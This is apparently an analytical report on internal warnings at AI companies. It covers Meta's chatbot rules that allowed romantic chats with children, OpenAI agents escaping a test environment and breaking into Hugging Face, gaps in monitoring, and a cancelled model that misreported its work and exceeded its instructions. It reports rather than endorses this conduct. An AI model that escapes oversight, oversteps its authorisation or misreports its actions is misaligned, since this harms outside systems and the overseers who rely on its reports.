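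Clegg's email shows that doubts about the companions extended beyond junior staff. He asked whether sexual conversation was "really what we want these products to be known for". This was an argument about the product's reputation, the kind of argument with which responsible-AI staff at other companies had most success. Teenagers nevertheless kept access to the companions until January 2026, a year after Clegg left.

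Meta's chatbots broke even the limits that Zuckerberg reportedly supported. In April 2025, 14 months after the message in which he opposed using under-18 characters for romance, The Wall Street Journal found that the chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters and took part in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. Either staff had not fully carried out his instruction or their safeguards had failed. Convincing the chief executive may therefore not be enough, because someone still has to build the restriction and check that it works.

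### Rules that several departments approved

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document ran to more than 200 pages and set out which answers were acceptable from Meta AI, the company's assistant, and from its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The staff who built and trained these products circulated it among themselves.

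The document's section on users who describe themselves as children called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. One permitted example described an eight-year-old as a "work of art". *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that the rules did forbid a chatbot from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay. The document set the outer limit of what a chatbot could write, and "acceptable" responses were not necessarily ideal or preferable.

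Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Stone said the content was "inconsistent with our policies", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm*, and Meta called its inclusion an error.

It's hard to believe that this was only a wording mistake. The rules allowed romance but not descriptions of sex, so somebody had thought about where the limit should be. Senator Ed Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, also pointed out that the document repeatedly used children in its examples even though Meta says it bans them from its platforms. The digital rights group EFF (2026) says the ban covers under-13s and dates from 2006.

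The limit in the rules resembles the one that the February 2024 message attributed to Zuckerberg, which blocked explicit conversations but not romance. This could be a coincidence. None of the published messages shows that he saw the rules or that whoever wrote them was following his instructions.

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz found that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. The list of approvals does not show what the approvers read, whether any of them objected, or what would have happened if one had refused, so the review may have been less able to catch a bad rule than its breadth suggests.

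A lawyer may have checked whether the rules broke a law, and an engineer may have checked whether Meta could train a chatbot to follow them. Each could have assumed that someone else had considered children's safety. Because the document was so long, some approvers may never have read the passage. Others may have read it and thought it acceptable, or objected and then signed after losing the argument. Requiring approval from more departments does little to help if each relies on the others to consider children's safety.

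The chief ethicist's approval is just as hard to interpret, because the job title doesn't show whether the ethicist had blocking authority or only an advisory role. If the role was advisory, refusing to sign might have changed nothing, but if the ethicist could block approval, Meta had a safeguard that the ethicist did not use. Horwitz also doesn't list child-safety staff separately among the approvers, so it's unclear whether Sinha's or Davis's colleagues ever saw the passage.

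Meta could have avoided some of this uncertainty by recording objections alongside the approvals. Its privacy settlement already requires a similar record for rejected privacy safeguards. If the people who approved the chatbot rules kept such a record, it has not become public.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. This distinction matters for the "non-censorship" argument in the meeting summary, because a company that stops its own chatbot from flirting with a child is only deciding what its product should do, rather than restricting someone else's speech as it would by deleting a user's post.

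### What changed the product, and when

Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. Reuters sent its questions earlier in August 2025, so the removal took two weeks at most. The employees had discussed the rejection of parental controls 17 months earlier.

Meta itself said that it changed the written rules after outside questions, which is strong evidence that the questions caused the change. Meta then introduced new rules requiring its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers.

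In January 2026, Meta said it had suspended all teenagers' access to the companions until it built a new version. This went further than the employees' 2024 proposal, which would have left the decision to parents. It came two years after Sinha's warning and five months after the Reuters report on the rules.

The cause of this second change is less certain. Meta announced it in the week before the New Mexico messages became public. The jury trial began on 2 February, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). Meta had handed over the messages and must have expected some of them to become public. It may have acted because of the trial, the anger in Congress or the earlier press reports, or because its own staff had concluded that the companions needed rebuilding. Several of these probably contributed, but the timing makes it unlikely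 that the warnings of 2024 would have been enough on their own.

Outside pressure did not always work quickly either. Markey's letter repeated an earlier request that Meta keep minors away from its chatbots. The passage on romantic conversations was still in the rules four months after The Wall Street Journal's article. Meta acted fastest when a reporter asked about specific sentences in its own document, which it could not easily defend or blame on users misusing the product.

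The internal warnings may have helped produce the limits of February 2024, without which the companions could have been worse. And because Sinha, Davis and Clegg had put their objections in writing, New Mexico could use them as evidence two years later. An employee who raises a concern only in conversation leaves no written record for a court to find, although a company that recognizes this may discourage its staff from writing their concerns down.

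### The New Mexico verdict

Torrez sued Meta in December 2023, shortly before the companions' release in early 2024, so his case initially concerned other harms. He alleged that Meta had made false public statements about its platforms' safety while knowing that the platforms facilitated the sexual exploitation of children. Meta told the jury that it "did not deceive anyone" and had repeatedly warned the public that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026).

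On 24 March 2026, the jury found against Meta. It counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, and the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each came to $375 million, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. The jury didn't have to decide whether Zuckerberg had overruled his safety staff, so its verdict doesn't settle the dispute about the messages.

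Judge Bryan Biedscheid dealt with chatbots in a second phase of the case. On 6 August, he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance because they contributed to a youth mental health crisis and facilitated child sexual exploitation. He ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He also ordered the company to prevent children in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized" interactions with its chatbots, according to KSL NewsRadio, and limited adults' use of them.

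The order legally requires Meta to do something it had already said it would do, which matters most if the company brings the companions back for teenagers. But the order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta said it would appeal. By late August it had not done so, but it had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state from collecting the money in the meantime, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B*.

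### The national settlement

On 26 August 2026, Meta settled a separate case with a coalition of attorneys general, who had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. A federal judge approved the deal within hours, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join.

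The settlement does not seem to cover the companions directly. The summary in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s, a block on use between midnight and 6 am, stronger parental supervision tools and an independent auditor. It contains no terms on chatbots, though Meta's promise to maintain and improve its "existing teen content safety measures" might be broad enough to include some chatbot safeguards.

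Torrez noticed the same gap. He told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that he had hoped for a national version of New Mexico's "direct ban" on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. He still called the deal real progress. He has an interest in presenting his own state's result as stronger, but California's summary supports him on this point.

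Phil Weiser, the attorney general of Colorado, which joined the settlement, said the same day that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Torrez was already drafting a state law on them. Until such laws or further lawsuits set limits, Meta's own rules and the people who approve them will largely determine what a new AI companion may say to a teenager outside New Mexico.

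## OpenAI in 2026: warnings before a security incident, and three dismissals

Months before OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no further protections. The New York Times published their account on 29 September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

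The reporters saw the messages, so the exchange almost certainly took place. The claim that nothing followed is less certain because it relies on the two employees' anonymous accounts.

At Meta, staff and leaders had disagreed about what a chatbot could say to users. The OpenAI emails concerned models still in testing, so the danger arose before a launch review would normally consider it. Testing can also harm outsiders, as it did with Uber's test cars. But OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development only for models at its highest risk level, Critical. If the models had a lower rating, the two employees had no clear rule to cite and had to rely on persuasion.

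### Other warnings about security

The emails were part of a longer series of complaints. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same article, staff had raised concerns about testing for months and had also asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage everyday security work had weaknesses. The two employees said the company ignored such questions or acted too slowly.

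Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. It is unclear whether Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails.

Five people told Reuters that some OpenAI staff had complained about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, reprinted by AsiaOne, 2026). These staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Staff took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

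OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, under strict access controls. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

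Security researchers outside OpenAI had similar trouble getting its attention. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was sad to see the researchers go to such lengths to expose OpenAI's weaknesses. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, said the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500. Someone without friends at OpenAI might have waited much longer for the warning to reach people with authority.

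Drew Pusateri, another OpenAI spokesperson, said the company takes every report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers find. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its security faster.

### The attack and the investigations

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also discussed the incident at the Black Hat security conference, and The Next Web credited it with not hiding the incident.

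OpenAI then let outsiders examine its internal records. Two staff members of METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Their investigation concentrated on the agents, whereas the NTSB had also examined how Uber's managers ran their tests. The AI blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own technical report did not fill that gap, because it contained little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. The public therefore learned much more about the models than about the executives who had decided how to test them.

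Two members of Congress wanted more information. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit" and that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. Representative Casar's office (2026) said in a letter that OpenAI's written answers of 31 August were insufficient because the company had not released the logs he requested. It also said the answers revealed "significant security errors" by OpenAI and by the makers of software it relied on.

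### How OpenAI responded

In August, after the attack, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. He has since taken charge of the effort to secure the company's internal systems.

As a product executive in charge of the security work, Sottiaux can reassign engineers without persuading another department. But he also answers for products that the work may delay, so if a deadline and a security fix conflict, he has to weigh them himself, as the head of operations did in Uber's self-driving unit.

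On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators wider access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet. It paused training of its most advanced models and began a full review of their unusual behaviour. On 28 September, it said it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

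OpenAI also improved its monitoring, the subject of the two employees' emails. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described gaps in the system that OpenAI had used in July, including training runs that nobody was monitoring when the outside testers began. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

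OpenAI announced on 2 November that it would bring outside researchers into another round of security work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Better monitoring before the attack would almost certainly have cost less than the security work that followed. But executives who had never seen a model attack another company may have found it hard to justify even a short delay.

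### Whether the warning could have prevented the attack

The two employees had identified a real weakness. Months after they wrote, METR found gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI's review in September found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

Their warning was also fairly general, at least as reported. They said that OpenAI was not watching its models closely enough, but there is no sign that they predicted an attack on another company or asked OpenAI to suspend its tests. Suspending the tests would have prevented the attack for as long as the suspension lasted, whereas closer monitoring would have helped only if someone had understood the results and stopped the agents in time.

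Any monitoring or safeguards that OpenAI added in response to the emails could easily have failed. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the agents' activity, the earliest in late May, when an internal team observed some of it. More monitoring would have produced more signs like this one, but OpenAI had not acted on the sign it already had. The safeguards it added after the attack also failed at first.

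Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. OpenAI has the most known cases, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who often criticises the company, called its safeguards especially bad, but even he said its competitors were not much better. Some of the danger therefore came from the models and from testing methods common in the industry, and a better answer to the two emails would not have changed that.

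If OpenAI had acted on the warning, it would probably have discovered the attack sooner and might have limited the damage. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have prevented the attack.

The executives' reply is open to criticism even without hindsight. OpenAI's leaders presumably receive many warnings and can't delay a test for each one, but they could have explained why the existing monitoring was good enough or why the risk was too small to justify a delay. Their reported answer was about the release date. It gave the employees no reason to doubt their warning and didn't help OpenAI's leaders find out whether the warning was correct. The executives may have discussed the risk more fully elsewhere, but if so, the employees apparently saw no result.

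### Three dismissals

On 1 October, two days after the Times article, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) says the Journal's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. No published account identifies any of the three as a sender of the emails to executives.

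All three described on social media what OpenAI had told them.

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say they were given | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | Helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and worked on keeping models possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
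| Tomek Korbak | Helped investigate the attack and was METR's technical contact | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

Korbak said he was told the reason for his dismissal only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. He said that after a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Working under a head of safety did not protect Korbak from dismissal, though it is unclear who made the decision.

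OpenAI first said that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI later told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once and that these violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini reported on 9 October that the company had still not disclosed the specific violations.

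On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter addressed to the Safety Advisory Group and two other bodies that oversee or advise OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. They urged OpenAI to make sure its models can still be monitored, to let outside evaluators work inside the company as it had promised, and to preserve an open culture. They also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September.

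OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader said the company strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations. The leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

### Whether OpenAI was retaliating

The dismissals look suspicious because two of the three employees had helped investigate an embarrassing failure at OpenAI. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Wang had also coined "pacing", the word the July open letter on slowing AI development used for its proposal. Balesni called OpenAI's reasons a pretext and said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

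But much of this would also be true if OpenAI were telling the truth. Employees who work with outside evaluators have more opportunities than most to annoy their leaders and to share something they shouldn't. Safety staff would probably post about safety after an incident like this one anyway. Their roles and posts are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI retaliated against them or dismissed them for an ordinary breach of the rules.

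The three employees' replies also do not rule out OpenAI's account. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but that does not settle whether he told METR something he was supposed to withhold. According to the letter, Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He could have done so and still skipped a required approval, which would fit OpenAI's phrase about established procedures. Wang explained publicly why she still had access to the executive's inbox, but did not say whether she opened it after the recruiting work had ended. OpenAI's records could presumably show this.

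OpenAI also has good reason to be strict about information. Later in October, US authorities charged one of its engineers with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. They also said he had used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty. The charges became public after the dismissals and have no known connection with them. But a company with reason to fear spies may punish carelessness it would once have ignored when employees handle information.

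OpenAI's refusal to give details is harder to defend. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to put its concerns to the three former employees in writing, which would not have exposed anyone's private information to the public. A company may also want to avoid saying anything that former employees could use in court, but if OpenAI's investigation was as thorough as it says, it should have been able to tell Korbak which messages broke which rule.

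The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treats other people who commit similar breaches. Uber enforced its phone policy so unevenly that a manager could have used it to get rid of a particular operator. OpenAI's dismissal of three outspoken safety staff would look much worse if it usually gives a warning for such breaches, while the case for retaliation would be weak if it usually dismisses people for them. It would also help to know whether the investigation began before the three started to attract attention.

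Both explanations could be partly true. Leaders who distrust an employee may examine that employee's messages more closely and find a real violation they would have missed in someone else's. On the evidence available in early October, the allegation of retaliation was plausible but unproven. How a court would separate a mixed motive from a lawful one depends on which whistleblower law applies.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or limiting evaluators' access. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation, and METR published its critical report on monitoring three weeks after the dismissals. The publication is only modest evidence in OpenAI's favour, because METR's testers may have received their access before the dispute began. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

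### David Robinson's resignation

In the same week, another OpenAI employee, David Robinson, explained in an essay for The Atlantic why he had left. He had previously led transparency work on the safety team. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He argued that this approach makes failures inevitable, and that they become more dangerous as the models become more capable. His main example was OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing.

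Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and said they "try to make good choices". His criticism is more useful than a complaint about one bad executive, because replacing an executive would not fix the problem he describes. That problem resembles the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan documented in the shuttle programme.

Trial and error worked tolerably well when OpenAI could reverse its mistakes, as it did by withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, but an attack on someone else's systems can't be undone. The argument for safeguards like those of the nuclear industry is strongest for such irreversible harms. Requiring these safeguards for every change in a chatbot's tone would be expensive and prevent little harm.

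Robinson resigned, so his case is not evidence that OpenAI punishes critics. His essay also doesn't show that OpenAI employees feel free to criticise the company, because he published it after deciding to leave.

### The effect on staff who stayed

The dismissals may have discouraged other employees, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Colleagues know that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs, but they cannot see the investigation, so an employee deciding whether to call an evaluator will act on what they believe happened.

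The earlier example shows how little that belief has to change to silence an engineer. The engineer expected a benefit of 2 from a warning and rated career damage at 50. If the chance of dismissal seems to be 2%, the expected damage is 1, so the engineer speaks up. If the dismissals raise that estimate to 5%, the expected damage is 2.5, and the engineer stays silent. The numbers are invented, but the effect is the same even if the engineer has misjudged the risk of dismissal.

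The three former employees say this has already happened. They wrote that communications about their dismissal had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". Wang said the message to those who remained was that they "could be next, without being told why". These claims come from people in a dispute with the company, though they probably heard from former colleagues. There is no published survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after the dismissals.

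Later leaks do not settle the matter either. Five people described OpenAI's security problems to Reuters for its November article, but they spoke anonymously, and some of those who had raised concerns had already left. People may talk to a reporter because they no longer trust their company's internal channels, so leaks could increase while warnings to managers decrease.

Still, the dismissals probably made some staff more cautious, particularly about talking to outsiders. The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had unsettled staff at Google, and OpenAI's explanation was vaguer than the one Google gave for Mitchell's. Employees who hear only of "sensitive information", and not exactly what a dismissed colleague did wrong, may avoid the whole subject, including conversations that OpenAI wants them to have.

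OpenAI's memo denying retaliation probably did little to reassure employees, since a company that had retaliated would also deny it. They would learn more from a written rule that lists what they may tell an evaluator, what they must remove first, and who has to approve it. OpenAI would benefit from such a rule even if all three dismissals were justified. It has promised to give outside evaluators wider access, so more of its employees will soon have the kind of conversation that Korbak says he was dismissed for.

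## When researchers move their employers, 2026

The day after news broke of the three dismissals at OpenAI, the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a small group of researchers with "extraordinary influence" over OpenAI and its rivals. They had publicly opposed company strategy, and some of that strategy had changed. This counts against the view that technical staff can only advise. But the clearest changes concerned politics and public policy, where a company can change its position without delaying a product.

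### A donation and two state bills

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees told Axios they had helped change OpenAI's position on regulation. The company had resisted regulation and the candidates who supported it, but it began working more closely with lawmakers in several states. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

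Staff pressure is only one possible cause. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted as political hostility to AI grew and safety incidents drew more scrutiny. Once executives saw some regulation as inevitable, they focused on getting rules that suited them. That strategy explains backing an audit bill at the last minute at least as well as employee pressure does. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside the company but said that its policy positions ultimately came from what it saw in its own technology.

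Some of the testimony about the researchers' influence comes from people with no wish to flatter them. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Outsiders frustrated with a company may exaggerate its staff's role, and a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner. Still, the complaint makes it harder to dismiss the researchers' account as boasting.

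### The pacing letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced AI so safety could catch up, according to NPR. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in a statement attached to the letter that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety".

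By the end of September, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. Sam Altman said that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards for the most capable systems, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to give researchers time to build such safeguards. President Trump called the idea of a slowdown a "hoax", according to NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

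The letter came first, so it may have influenced the two chief executives. But they had also seen the attacks that alarmed their staff, and might have reached the same view without it. Agreeing also committed them to fairly little, because the signers wanted the whole industry to slow down. A chief executive could support them and keep releasing models until competitors agreed to stop.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, went further and resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity this decade, and that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on *alignment* (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).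 Coxon also urged other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports.

Another colleague, Samuel Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Fortune (2026) reported his view that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

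Hubinger seems to have kept his job after agreeing with Coxon, since NV still described him as Anthropic's head of alignment science in late November. That is a good sign for open debate at the company. But his agreement was less defiant than it sounds, because Anthropic's leaders had long warned of similar dangers, and Marks's explanation resembles the company's argument against slowing down alone.

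The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to establish. It drew lawmakers' attention, and Amodei's essay followed the public exchange with Hubinger. But according to Fortune (2026), both companies had already paused some model evaluations in the summer, when they disclosed that models had escaped from tests. Coxon's resignation in September can't have caused that pause. Someone who has left also can't threaten to leave again, although one resignation may make executives take the next employee's threat more seriously.

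### Where the bargaining power comes from

Curi attributes the researchers' influence mainly to their scarcity. Few people can make the best models better, and in 2025 competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers also have vesting schedules that may let them leave without giving up much of their pay. Many other AI workers fear losing their shares if they speak up.

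Suppose delaying a launch would cost a company $10 million. A researcher whose departure would cost $200 million asks for the delay, and executives think there is a 10% chance that the researcher will quit if they refuse. Refusing has an expected cost of $20 million, so agreeing is cheaper. If a product engineer who would cost $500,000 to replace asks for the same delay and is just as likely to quit, refusing has an expected cost of only $50,000. More than 200 such engineers would have to ask before agreeing became cheaper.

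These made-up figures don't account for whether the request is a good one. The product engineer may have found the leak of home addresses, while the famous researcher may know little about the product. People who are hard to replace have more bargaining power, whether or not they know the most about the risk.

Researchers may be able to influence their employers without threatening to leave. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, which suggests that some people at the top already consider the risk of losing them. Researchers with a large following on X can also embarrass an employer without leaking anything, and many AI companies give their researchers a lot of freedom to post.

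Acting together protects people who lack these advantages. The engineer in the earlier example stayed silent because the expected harm to their career, 5, exceeded the expected benefit of 2. If a thousand colleagues sign the same letter and the chance of career damage falls from 10% to 2%, the expected harm falls to 1. The engineer should then sign, even if the letter is no more likely to succeed than a private warning.

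### Staff who are easier to ignore

The people most likely to find an ordinary fault in a product often have less bargaining power than researchers. Product engineers may be well paid and able to find other work, but a company can usually replace one without falling behind its rivals. Privacy staff may be in a worse position, because a product manager who wants to launch on time may welcome a strict reviewer's threat to quit.

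Contractors often work for another firm, so the AI company can end their assignment without dismissing anyone. They may also lack access to internal forums where employees organise. Foreign staff can have more to lose. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or another legal way to stay. A sought-after researcher would probably have several offers by then, but a junior tester might not.

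Large numbers can partly make up for this, as Google's staff showed in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Google could do what the Maven protesters asked on its own, and at little cost, by letting a small contract expire. The signers of the pacing letter wanted an industry-wide slowdown, which no single company could deliver. Google's staff did not win a permanent change, though, because the company dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

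### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Military contracts and donations are not product launches. OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models in 2026 but gave different reasons.

| Model | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August | Slowed its release | It could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity risk |
| Anthropic's "Model 2", August | Had no plans to release it | It was one of many exploratory versions |
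| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Cancelled its release | It was less honest than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions |
| A recent Anthropic model, reported in November | Delayed its training | The company wanted more security |

Researchers' objections are most prominent in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the cancellation on 28 September in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), which reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. It would also use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

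Jain described a trade-off between these faults and what OpenAI calls laziness. A model should keep working when it meets an obstacle, but not exceed its authority to get past it. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but fell short of OpenAI's standard on safety and alignment, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's report.

OpenAI held back the version between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, and probably not because of a threshold in the company's safety framework. A threshold had slowed GPT-6 Astra in August, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports, but reaching the Critical level did not prevent a release. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release GPT-6 Astra broadly and at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to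 Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was also at the Critical level.

It is hard to separate the test results from the staff objections here, because the researchers' concerns came from the testing. The tests probably mattered more than the objections alone. Earlier in the year, two OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak monitoring, and the reply they got was about the schedule. In 2025, testers who found a GPT-4o update slightly off were overruled because data from users was favourable. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra, however, could show that it was worse than the model it would replace, and the head of safety systems defended the decision in public.

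The cancellation also fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat deception and other bad behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, and is the best public sign so far that the promise has had some effect. It does not show that the researchers had the authority to block a launch, since Jain explained the decision but someone else may have made it.

OpenAI's leaders had other reasons to be careful that week. They had just paused training of the company's most advanced models and disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Brockman was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Releasing a model that had tested as more deceptive would have been awkward even if no researcher had objected.

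However, OpenAI held its annual developer conference the day after the announcement and had used past conferences to introduce new models, so cancelling the release had a downside. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release the model, while Beaumont described a delay. For customers, it amounted to a delay of less than seven weeks, because a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

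The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, had some of the same weaknesses. According to OpenAI's safety report, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI may reasonably have considered this less serious than the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. If so, the researchers helped to stop one version but did not establish the principle that any loss of honesty is enough to stop a model.

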